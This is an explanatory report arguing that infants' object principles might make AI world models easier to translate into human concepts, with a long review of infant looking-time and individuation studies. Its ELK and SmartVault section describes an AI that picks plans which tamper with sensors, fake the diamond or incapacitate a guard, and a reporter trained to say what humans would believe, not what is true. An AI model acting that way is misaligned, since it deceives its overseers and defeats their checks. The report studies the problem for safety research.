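# What infant object cognition suggests about making AI world models legible to humans

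## The problem: a model can predict well in terms people cannot read

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from an action. Engineers usually make one by training a large neural network, adjusting it until its predictions match recorded data. This training rewards accurate prediction but not storing information in a form people can read. Many developmental psychologists hold that infants in the first months of life already divide scenes into objects by a few general principles: objects hold together, move on connected paths and affect one another by touch. Adults also talk and reason about their surroundings largely in terms of such objects. This raises the question of whether people could more easily translate an AI world model into their own concepts if it had the same units, either because its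 designers built them in or because training produced them.

### World models, latent variables and ontologies

Suppose a child rolls a ball behind a sofa. Someone watching expects the ball to come out at the far end a second later, and expects to see it sooner if somebody pulls the sofa away. An AI system trained on video of the room would use its world model to make the same predictions. While the ball is out of sight, its position is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

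The watcher thinks in terms of a ball, a sofa, a floor and their positions. These are part of the watcher's ontology, the set of things and properties a person or model uses to represent the world. A network might predict the ball's return equally well using, say, several hundred numbers that jointly encode how patches of colour tend to shift, with no single number representing the ball. But someone who wanted to know where the ball is now could look it up only in a model that has a variable for the ball's position. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's variables do not correspond to human concepts.

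A model is legible when people can both find the parts of it that correspond to their own concepts and read those parts' values correctly. A researcher might find a number inside the network that rises and falls with a ball's position in every test video, but later misjudge the position because the number tracks the ball's shadow.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines what is latent relative to the observer. In one of its examples, astronomers inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In a second example, which is closer to the problem with AI, a drone streams camera images and laser range measurements to both a person and an AI. The sizes and shapes of the objects around the drone are latent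 for both. Because the person cannot interpret the raw laser points, the AI may have much better estimates of shape and distance, even though both receive the same data.

### The SmartVault

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including what people cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Its standard example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and moving parts that an AI can operate to stop thieves.

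The AI picks its actions using a trained predictor, which takes the camera's recent footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the vault carried them out. People judge whether the outcomes in predicted footage are good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many candidate sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage this model scores highest. This design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves, and many useful sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

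The design fails because some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage looks fine and people score it highly, so the search selects such a plan. This happens even when the predictor forecasts the footage correctly.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support adding them. But they do not want to rely on cameras, because a capable enough planner might defeat every sensor at once. A human guard who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. Christiano and colleagues would rather get at the information the predictor already has.

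Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in the limited sense that the tampering figures somewhere in the computation behind its forecast. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to fake the picture, the computation must take the faking into account, or the forecast would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues also set aside the philosophy of knowledge and treat a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. Questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" are about plain facts that people understand, even if the events that led to them are obscure. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

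To get answers, the developers attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers human questions from the predictor's internal state. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. In these, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. People label these cases with the right answers, and the developers hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the plans get harder.

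### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how this hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which, and probabilities specify how strongly. Fixing the values of some variables yields probabilities for the others. Christiano and colleagues grant that no real network is this tidy, but they argue that a sound training method should also work in the tidy case, so a failure there still counts against it.

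An earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the human side in symbols. Let *S* be the set of states the world can be in according to the human's model, and let *O*(*s*) be what a person would observe in state *s*. Faced with a question *q* and an observation *ω*, an idealised human works out how probable each state is given the observation, and answers from that:

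HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

The AI's model covers the same observations but has its own set of states, *S′*. This is a problem because Answer is defined for probabilities over *S*, and the predictor supplies probabilities over *S′*.

The reporter can get around this in two ways. It can convert what the predictor has inferred about *S′* into probabilities over *S* and apply Answer to the result. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator, and its answers describe what the model represents. The reporter can instead ignore nearly everything the predictor has inferred and compute HumanAnswer from only the footage and the actions. This is the human simulator, and its answers describe what a human observer would believe.

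Take the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and run both reporters through some cases.

| Case | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries it off in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief takes it and hangs an obvious photograph over the lens | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
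| Later use: a thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect false image | Diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

In the training cases, the footage shows people enough to get the answer right, so what a person would believe matches what is true. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. This means the data don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network step by step to lower the loss, toward either one. If a person mislabels even one training case, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake and so scores better than the direct translator.

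The two reporters give different answers only when the false image is good enough to fool a person. The direct translator then reports the theft, because it uses the part of the predictor's state that registers it, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would give after seeing a picture of a diamond, that all is well. Developers cannot fix this by adding such cases to the training set, because they do not have the true labels. Friedl and colleagues state the general restriction that a training objective cannot depend directly on anything the developers cannot observe. They also prove that no feedback scheme based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. If the search procedure relies on a human simulator, it will again pick plans that would fool a human.

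### What a translation has to do

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short post announcing this work, describes the main obstacle as finding a map from the AI's world model to the one in a person's head. The full report gives a simple example. The human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. A short function can translate between them by searching the positions until it finds the diamond, then setting the human's variable to whichever option covers that position.

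The function can be this short because the predictor's list of things that might occupy a position already includes the diamond. If the entries were kinds of atom, the function would also have to specify which arrangements of carbon make up a diamond and where one such arrangement stops and the next begins. And because the owner is asking about one particular stone, the function would have to follow that stone through time to detect whether a thief had swapped it for another real diamond. A representation in terms of objects supplies both boundaries and sameness over time, but here the translator would have to supply them itself.

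Christiano and colleagues admit in their notes that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do in general, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables. They add that a realistic human model would not store the diamond's location in a single variable, since there is not always exactly one diamond whose location is uncertain.

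### How the two ontologies might differ

They describe three kinds of ontology mismatch.

In a lower-level mismatch, the AI models the world in smaller pieces than people do. For example, people might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids, while the AI uses atoms in empty space. Counting the people in a room then requires a function that translates atoms into molecules, molecules into solid bodies, and solid bodies into people, and the function grows with each layer. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful for reasoning but do not think it is very likely. If it did happen, they would expect the right translation to be relatively easy to identify.

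An AI can also think at a higher level than people do, using abstractions they lack and leaving out details that matter to them. For example, an AI might make long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without ever referring to what any individual believes or wants. One could still derive predictions about individuals from those principles, but the AI's ontology would be very different from ours, and training might well produce the human simulator instead.

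The authors are "by far most worried" about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They can only sketch what this might look like. Rules of thumb about how to think might be mixed with beliefs about the world, or the model might reason directly from tangled correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence was the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could make no sense of much else. This evidence is suggestive at most, and the authors say a less worrying possibility is also plausible, that models mostly use familiar concepts nobody has located yet.

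Representing objects would probably help much more with some of these mismatches than with others. A model that already groups atoms into bounded, lasting bodies leaves much less to translate than one that represents only the atoms. Objects would help less with an AI that forecasts the course of whole societies without representing individuals at all. How much they would help in the messy case is harder to predict. Designers can give a network a compartment for each object, but training might still put the information that matters somewhere else, and then the compartments would only make the model look readable.

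### The argument in five premises

The case for using infants' object principles to make world models legible rests on five claims:

1. Young infants divide scenes into objects by a few general principles.
2. These principles help people share concepts and learn one another's words.
3. An AI's world model can have the same units.
4. A model with those units is easier to translate into human concepts.
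5. Easier translation helps to elicit what the model knows.

The premises belong to different fields, and evidence for one does not support the next. Infants could parse the world as the first premise describes, while adults get most of their shared concepts from culture and schooling. The last step does not follow automatically either, because training can produce a human simulator even when a short, accurate translation exists within the system.

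A brief search found no published work that makes the whole argument, so this report assembles it from separate literatures. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) is one of several works that come close. It proposes giving AI systems the knowledge that infants seem to start with, as priors, which are dispositions to favour some interpretations before the relevant data arrive. One example is that objects cannot act on each other at a distance but agents can. If two things seem to interact across a gap, a system with this prior can conclude at once that at least one of them is an agent. The proposal is also meant to make world models interpretable and to help with alignment. However, its main route to alignment is for the AI to infer other agents' world models, including their preferences, and act on those preferences, whereas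 ELK is about people reading the AI's model.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values, and that using the same words doesn't prove they do. It cites an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. It also discusses the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached rabbit part, and no amount of pointing can settle which. The paper suggests aligning concepts through language grounded in the senses and through continued interaction. It does not build on the object principles.

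Wentworth and Lorell's *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) comes closest to the full argument. It starts from the fact that children learn a new word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. If a child's visual input were a million bits and a word could mean any yes-or-no property of that input, the child would have to be told whether the word applied to each of the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that words must have few possible meanings, and that different minds must be able to match those meanings up. They want to use this to decide what to look for inside neural networks, and they sketch a model of nouns and verbs for rigid objects, using a falling teacup as an example. They assume that the two minds share a sense of which things are near each other in space and time, which is a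 weaker assumption than the principles psychologists attribute to infants.

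## What infants treat as an object: cohesion, continuity and contact

Infants of a few months cannot describe what they see and can barely reach for it, so most of the evidence about how they divide up a scene comes from measuring how long they look. When an experimenter shows a baby the same display repeatedly, the baby looks at it less and less, a decline psychologists call habituation. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, counted a baby as habituated once it looked at three showings in a row for at most half as long as at the first three, and then changed the display. Babies generally look longer at a new display, and longest at the ones that adults judge most different from the old one. If looking time rises little for a new display, the baby probably sees it as similar to the old one.

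In violation-of-expectation experiments, researchers show a baby a possible event and an impossible one. If the baby looks longer at the impossible event, they infer that the baby expected something else. The two events always look different too, so careful experimenters try to make the possible event look at least as new as the impossible one, so that visual novelty alone cannot easily explain the longer look. Psychologists have used the method for over 35 years (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*) and have applied it to expectations about people's minds and morals as well as about physics.

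### Three principles with two parts each

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke concluded from both kinds of experiment that infants reason about physical objects using three principles. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) divides each principle into two parts, and an event can violate either one.

| Principle | Definition | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A moving object keeps its connectedness and its boundaries | It comes apart (connectedness), or it merges with another object (boundedness) |
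| Continuity | A moving object traces exactly one connected path over space and time | It disappears in one place and turns up in another (a gap in the path), or it passes through another object (solidity) |
| Contact | Objects affect one another's motion if and only if they touch | One object hits another with no effect (action on contact), or moves it across a gap (no action at a distance) |

Under these principles, an object is a bounded, connected thing that moves as a whole and separately from its surroundings. Researchers often call this a "Spelke object". The definition does not include colour, shape, function or kind, so a cup, a stone and half a brick all qualify.

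*Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) gives an earlier and more exact account of how a viewer could get from visible surfaces to objects. Two points on visible surfaces lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them (cohesion), and on different objects only if no such path links them (boundedness). Continuity and solidity then follow, given two modest assumptions. The first is that each point moves continuously. A viewer can assign points to one object only if they stay connected the whole time, so the object must exist the whole time and its path has no gaps. The second is that the viewer represents at most one surface point at each location. Two objects cannot share a point, because there is no boundary between a point and itself, so they cannot be in the same place at once. The 1990 account also had a separate principle of rigidity, by which viewers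 see objects as moving rigidly whenever they can, but the 1994 list leaves it out.

### Cohesion and the partly hidden rod

Kellman and Spelke tested 32 infants with a mean age of just under four months. Half watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a wooden block that hid its middle. Once these babies had habituated, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed them a complete rod and two pieces of rod with a gap where the block had been. The two pieces matched what the babies had seen, so if babies perceive only visible surfaces, the complete rod should have surprised them.

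Instead, the babies looked longer at the pieces. Compared with the last habituation trial, they looked only 0.6 seconds longer when they first saw the complete rod, but 32.2 seconds longer when they first saw the pieces. The other 16 babies had habituated to a display in which the top of the rod moved and the bottom stayed still. They looked about equally at both, with increases of 8.2 and 7.9 seconds. The effect is large, but it came mostly from the first pair of test trials and was absent in the second.

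The effect disappeared when the rod stood still. In a second experiment with 48 infants, those who had habituated to a stationary rod behind the block increased their looking by 3.5 seconds for the complete rod and 4.6 for the broken one, a difference that was not reliable. Adults easily see a single rod in this display. Its two visible ends line up and have the same colour and texture, and early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists held that people naturally group such surfaces into the simplest and most regular form. Four-month-olds did not group them this way, but they did not think the rod ended at the block either. In a third experiment, babies who had seen the stationary rod behind the block looked longer at two short pieces with a gap wider than the block than at a complete rod. Kellman and Spelke compare what the babies saw to an adult's impression that the room continues behind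 their own head, but in no definite form.

Later experiments that Spelke reviewed in 1990 support the same conclusion. Babies perceived the two visible ends of a moving object as connected just as strongly when the ends differed in colour and texture. Three-month-olds treated two stationary, touching objects as one unit, even when the objects differed in colour, texture and shape and their edges did not line up. When the objects moved separately, infants treated them as two, and *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes evidence for this from reaching as well as looking. Other tests show that young infants notice symmetry and misaligned contours, so poor eyesight does not explain their failure to separate touching objects. They apparently detect these relations but do not use them to find objects. Grouping by colour and alignment seems to develop later and piecemeal. Five-month-olds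 failed to connect the visible parts of a stationary shape even when the parts matched in colour and their edges lined up, while seven-month-olds succeeded.

### Continuity: a rotating screen and two narrow ones

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested solidity with 21 infants with a mean age of five months and twelve days. The babies habituated to a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose until it hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, and the box was still there when it returned. The experimenters used two identical stages and a one-way mirror, and switched the lights to replace the screen that had reached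 the box with one that had nothing in its way.

The babies had already seen the 180-degree swing during habituation, so if they simply preferred new movements, they should have looked longer at the possible event. They looked longer at the impossible one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand if babies had no preference. Another 22 infants saw the same two swings with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it, and they showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know both that a hidden box still exists and that a screen cannot pass through it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that babies learn the first of these at about nine months, when they begin to search for things they have seen someone hide.

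In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested the other part of the principle, that an object's path has no gaps. Four-month-olds watched a stage with two narrow screens ten centimetres apart. In the continuous event, a cylinder passed behind one screen, crossed the space between them and passed behind the other. In the discontinuous event, a cylinder went behind one screen and, after the right interval, a cylinder came out from behind the other, but nothing appeared in between. Adults reported one object in the continuous event and two in the discontinuous one. The experimenters then removed the screens and alternately showed the babies one cylinder and two cylinders. Babies who had taken the event to involve one object should find two cylinders more novel, and vice versa.

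The figures below are preferences for the two-cylinder display, measured as the difference in log looking time. A negative figure means the babies looked longer at the one-cylinder display.

| What the babies had watched | First experiment (24 infants) | Second experiment (47 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous event | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Neither event | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Discontinuous event | −0.19 | 0.07 |

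Continuity predicts this order, and the continuous and discontinuous groups differed reliably in both experiments. But each group differed reliably from the babies who had watched neither event in only one experiment, the continuous group in the second and the discontinuous group in the first. Spelke and colleagues therefore claim that the gap changed how babies perceived the object's identity, but draw no strong conclusion about how many objects the babies saw. The next section covers how infants count objects by their features.

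Infants appear to lack some expectations that would seem easier to learn. In one study that Spelke describes, six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden object ended up somewhere it could not have reached on a continuous, unobstructed path. They did not look longer when it ended up somewhere it could have reached only by an unexplained turn. Young infants may not expect unsupported things to fall to a surface either. Spelke argues that early knowledge captures the constraints that have no exceptions. Objects often swerve, and some things don't fall, but no everyday object gets from one place to another without passing through the space between.

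### Contact and collisions

A 2000 experiment by Laura Kotovsky and Renée Baillargeon, described in Saxe and Carey's 2006 review *The perception of causality in infancy*, tested both parts of the contact principle. Babies of seven and a half months saw an object near the foot of a ramp, with a barrier between the two that either blocked the way completely or had a gap in it. A screen then hid the place where any collision would happen, and a second object rolled down the ramp and out of sight. If the first object then moved, babies looked longer when the barrier was complete and the rolling object could not have touched it. If the first object stayed still, they looked longer when the gap would have let the rolling object through.

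Babies also make the reverse inference, from motion to contact. In a 1973 experiment by Ball, infants repeatedly watched one object go behind a screen, and then a second object, half hidden at the far side, set off in the same direction. They then saw the event without the screen. In one version the first object hit the second, and in the other it stopped short. These infants looked longer at the version without contact than infants who had not watched the hidden event did. Spelke reports a replication from 1993.

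These results could mean only that babies notice when things touch. In 1987, Leslie and Keeble tried to show that babies also represent one object as acting on the other. The lecture *Detecting Launching* explains the reasoning. Some six-month-olds habituated to a film in which one shape hit another, which immediately moved off. Others habituated to the same film with a pause between the two movements, which for adults removes the impression of a cause. The experimenters then ran each film backwards. This reverses the direction of movement in both films, but it also swaps which shape pushes and which gets pushed in the film without the pause. Infants who had watched that film regained more interest than those who had watched the film with the pause.

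The contact principle leaves out some of what infants know about collisions. Kominsky and Carey (2024), in *Infants' representations of michottean triggering events*, point to a limit in Newtonian physics. If an object of mass *m*<sub>A</sub> and speed *v*<sub>A</sub> hits a stationary object of mass *m*<sub>B</sub>, and the collision wastes no energy, the struck object moves off at speed

*v*<sub>B</sub> = 2*m*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>A</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)

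A stationary object struck by another can never move off at more than twice the striking object's speed, however light it is. If it leaves at three times that speed, another force must have acted on it. Infants of seven to nine months who had habituated to a collision in which both objects moved at the same speed looked longer when the struck object left at three times the striking object's speed than when it left at a third of it. When a pause separated the two movements, so that the collision did not seem to cause the second, infants looked equally long at both. But Kominsky and Carey found that infants of seven to eight months did not react when the two objects swapped roles in events that break Newtonian limits, so there is no good evidence yet that infants see those events as causal.

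### Glue, sand, shadows and people

If someone glues a red block to a blue one, the two count as one object under these principles, because they touch and move together. Four-month-olds seem to treat objects this way too. In experiments that Spelke describes, babies held a ring in each hand under a cloth. When the rings could move only together, the babies later looked longer at a picture of separate rings, as if they had felt a single object, even when the rings differed in weight, texture and shape. Spelke accepts that, for the same reason, the principles cannot separate a horse from its rider, and that people need some further process to do so, such as recognising horses. In the SmartVault from the previous section, a model with only these principles would have no grounds for treating the diamond and the pedestal under it as two things until something moved the diamond.

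An object that breaks in two violates cohesion. Cheries reports in *Some surprising limits on infants' persisting object representations* that splitting an object in half interferes with infants' ability to keep track of it. In a 2008 experiment by Cheries and colleagues, infants of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers into two containers and then crawled to one of them. They usually went to the container with more, but not when the experimenter had split one of the crackers in front of them. They could see every piece, and an adult would just count them, but infants apparently don't readily treat a split object as two objects.

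The principles fit sand and water less well, because a heap of sand does not keep its boundary when poured. In Huntley-Fenner et al. (2002), eight-month-olds could keep track of solid objects behind screens but not of poured sand. Infants still have some expectations about such materials. Hespos and vanMarle (2012) review studies of what infants know about objects and substances, including studies of solidity and cohesion. But a Spelke object is a poor unit for describing a spill, so reading a spreading puddle out of a world model would require another kind of variable.

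Shadows violate all three principles. A shadow can pass through another shadow, and it moves with the object that casts it without being pushed. Van de Walle et al. (1998) concluded that infants do not distinguish shadows from objects. Infants seemed to apply the constraints on objects to shadows too, and so to have wrong expectations about how shadows behave. Infants therefore lack a reliable way to tell what the principles apply to, and may treat a dark patch moving across the floor as an object.

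When human figures replace the objects in the hidden-collision display, infants stop expecting contact, as Kominsky and Carey note, presumably because people can set themselves in motion. But infants of 6 to 12 months expect a hand to move, lift or break an object only if it touches it, according to the studies that Liu et al. (2019) cite. A person can make another person, but not a cup, move from across a room. The prior that Da Costa and colleagues propose for AI systems, on which agents can act at a distance and objects cannot, is therefore looser than what infants seem to expect, because it would let a hand move a cup without touching it.

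### What a longer look measures

Nearly all of this evidence assumes that babies look longer when an event violates their expectations. Critics think simpler preferences may explain the longer looking. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) repeated the rotating screen experiment with 36 infants but habituated them to different events. Some saw the screen swing fully with no block present, some saw it stop at a block, and others saw it swing seemingly through the block. All of them then saw the same test events. If babies look longer at an event because it is impossible, they should do so whichever event they were habituated to. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking times instead depended on what was novel or familiar to each baby. Familiarity could also explain the original result, if babies who had not yet tired of the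 180-degree swing wanted to see more of it.

The control with the box to one side counts against this explanation, because the 180-degree swing was just as familiar there and infants showed no overall preference. The control does not rule it out completely, since infants who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, even though it was possible.

The best recent evidence on the general question is *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. It calculates two effects for each study. The violation effect is how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The visual-novelty effect is how much longer they looked at the expected event, which was new but unsurprising, than at the last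 showing before the test. The violation effect averaged 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect 1.7 seconds. In standardised units they were 0.29 and 0.24, which are both small and not reliably different.

Kunin and colleagues found that the violation effect and the visual novelty effect did not change together. Studies that let infants habituate fully, instead of showing them a fixed number of trials, had a larger novelty effect but no larger violation effect. The violation effect was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not change with age. These differences are good evidence that the violation effect is not only a response to visual novelty, though they do not establish what else infants are responding to.

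The meta-analysis calls for caution because one test suggested that small studies with weak or negative violation effects were missing from the literature, though another found no sign of this. Its 33 papers cover both physical events and the behavior of people and other agents, and they include none of the classic experiments above. The meta-analysis therefore supports the method more than it supports cohesion, continuity or contact in particular.

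The evidence from pupils is weaker. Surprise tends to widen pupils, so an impossible event should widen them too. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found the effect at 18 months but not at 10 months, which is twice the age of the infants in the rotating-screen study. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, did not find a clear general effect in pupils at 9 to 10 months either. Pupils may be a less sensitive measure at this age, or the looking times may have less to do with hidden objects than most researchers thought.

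Defenders of the method can cite experiments, reviewed by Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in which infants who had just seen an unexpected event were more likely to explore and learn about the objects involved. A preference for looking at a familiar movement would not obviously lead a baby to investigate the object afterwards.

### Perception or belief

Even if infants have these expectations, they might not believe anything about objects. The psychologist Brian Scholl treats the principles as part of mid-level vision, the processes that sort surfaces into units and keep track of them before a person recognises what they are. On this view, a baby's visual system tracks things that stay in one piece and move continuously, but the baby need not believe that objects behave this way. The tracking limits that Cheries found in infants resemble ones that psychologists had already found in adults, even though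 adults know that crackers break.

Collisions are a similar case. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte found in the 1940s that adults see one shape push another even when they know the shapes are lights on a wall. Saxe and Carey explain that this suggests a fast, automatic process unaffected by the viewer's beliefs. The lecture *Detecting Launching* points out that researchers have only verbal reports from adults and only discrimination between displays from infants, and casts doubt on whether either shows that people perceive causes at all. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, offer a perceptual account in place of the idea that infants reason from innate knowledge of objects.

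Children often don't act on these principles, though one would expect them to if the principles were beliefs. Hood, Carey and Prasada, in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, gave 153 two-year-olds search tasks based on the infant looking experiments. In one, a ball fell behind a screen where a hidden shelf would stop it. The children failed to search on the shelf, and at first they tended to look where they had seen the ball end up before. Five-month-olds seem to expect solid things to block one another, but these two-year-olds did not use that expectation to find the ball. They may have failed because searching also requires planning and holding back a habit. Even so, the expectation isn't available for every purpose.

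Other results fit badly with a purely visual process. Spelke describes a study in which four-month-olds watched a partly hidden rod from a moving chair. They saw the rod as connected when it moved with them, even though its image barely shifted in their eyes, but not when it stood still and only its image moved. The process that joins the rod's two visible ends must therefore use an estimate of motion in three-dimensional space. The results with the rings under the cloth suggest that it may also use input from touch. Infants also relax the contact principle for people, so what they know about a thing affects how they interpret its motion. Saxe and Carey conclude that this kind of evidence substantially undermines Michotte's claim that the perception of causes draws on only a few features of the visual input.

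Spelke and Scholl may disagree less than the words "knowledge" and "vision" suggest. In 1990 Spelke placed the representation of objects between the representation of surfaces and the recognition of familiar kinds, which is roughly where an account based on mid-level vision would place it. The first premise of the argument about AI requires only that infants divide scenes in this way, and both views allow that. The dispute matters more for predicting what a network that copies these principles would do. A network with infant-like tracking could accurately track a ball behind a sofa and still, like the two-year-olds, fail to use the ball's position when choosing where to search.

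## How infants tell how many objects there are, and how words attach to them

Suppose a toy duck comes out from the left side of a screen and goes back behind it, then a ball does the same on the right. An adult watching this separates the duck from the stage, follows it as it moves, concludes that the screen hides at least two things, and recognises one of them as a duck. An infant or an AI system may manage some of these four tasks and fail at others. The object principles mainly help with separating objects from their surroundings and tracking them. Deciding how many distinct objects an event involves is called object individuation. It depends on numerical identity, which means being the same individual, as opposed to looking alike. Two new tennis balls look alike but are different individuals, while a caterpillar is the same animal as the butterfly it turns into.

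Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) distinguish three types of information that people use to individuate objects: spatiotemporal information (where things are and how they move), property information (features such as colour and shape), and kind information (what sort of thing each one is).

Someone can also know how many objects there are without knowing which ones they are, so Kaldy and Leslie (2005) distinguish individuating an object from identifying it. *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues, 2012) describes a very simple task from 2002 in which infants saw two different objects and then a screen was removed. Babies of five and a half months were surprised to find only one object, but not to find two copies of the same one. They seem to have remembered how many objects there were but not their details. Babies of seven and a half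 months were surprised by both outcomes.

### Two toys and one screen

Philosophers use the word "sortal" for a concept that determines what counts as one thing and when it is the same thing again. For example, nobody can say how many there are in a pack of cards without knowing whether to count cards, suits or molecules. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, borrow this example from philosophy, along with one about a car in a crusher. The metal follows a continuous path throughout, but at some point the car stops existing, so whether the same thing survives depends on whether we are tracking a car or a physical object. Xu and Carey's object-first hypothesis is that young infants have only the general sortal "physical object" and acquire narrower ones, such as "duck" and "cup", later.

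Their experiments used the event with the duck and the ball. An experimenter hidden behind a curtain alternately moved the duck out on one side of a single wide screen and the ball out on the other, then turned the screen aside to reveal either both toys or only one. The babies had not seen the toys together before the screen moved. If they had worked out that there were two, a single toy should have surprised them.

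Babies prefer looking at two different toys anyway, so Xu and Carey measured this preference by showing babies the final displays without any toys coming out first. A group passes the test if seeing the toys emerge reduces or reverses its preference. The figures below are average looking times in seconds from two of the five experiments, with 16 babies in each group.

| Age | What the babies had just watched | One toy revealed | Two toys revealed |
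|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | No toys coming out | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months | Two toys coming out by turns | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months | Both toys in view together, then by turns | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 months (later experiment) | No toys coming out | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| The same babies | Two toys coming out by turns | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 12 months (later experiment) | No toys coming out | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| The same babies | Two toys coming out by turns | 8.7 | 7.7 |

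The ten-month-olds who saw the toys by turns looked at the displays as if they had seen nothing come out. Those who briefly saw both toys side by side did not show the preference for two toys, so babies of this age could tell that there were two toys from seeing them in different places at once. Twelve-month-olds could tell from the difference between a ball and a bottle alone. In the later experiment, 13 of the 16 ten-month-olds looked longer at two toys, compared with 4 of the 16 twelve-month-olds.

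Xu and Carey tested several more ordinary explanations for the failure. Babies who saw the same duck repeatedly lost interest, while those who saw a duck and a ball alternately did not, so they had noticed that the toys were different. Ten-month-olds also failed with bottles, balls, cups and books that their parents said they knew well, so the problem wasn't that the toys were unfamiliar. They failed even when the experimenters left each toy out until the baby had tired of it. Ten-month-olds still failed in a Danish experiment from 2000, cited by Baillargeon and colleagues, in which one of the two objects was the baby's favourite from home.

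The same change between 10 and 12 months appears when infants reach for objects. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000) took two objects out of a box and put them back, then let infants search the box. On some trials, the infants could find only one object. Twelve-month-olds kept searching for the other whether they had seen the objects together or one at a time, but ten-month-olds did so only if they had seen them together. This makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of measuring looking times.

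Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, found a similar pattern when nothing was hidden. They stood a cup on a shoe, or a duck on a car. Ten-month-olds treated the pile as two objects if they had seen one part move separately from the other, but the difference between a cup and a shoe was not enough. Twelve-month-olds could tell there were two objects without seeing any movement. This is the horse-and-rider problem, which Spelke accepted as a problem for her principles, and infants seem to start solving it around their first birthday.

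It is less clear what the ten-month-olds did think was behind the screen. Xu and Carey favour the view that the babies represented an object coming out on the left and an object coming out on the right without deciding whether they were the same. An adult does this on seeing a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a similar leaf there in the afternoon. The babies might instead have represented one object that was sometimes a duck and sometimes a ball. The data fit both accounts, because the babies' liking for two toys could have hidden any surprise at finding two.

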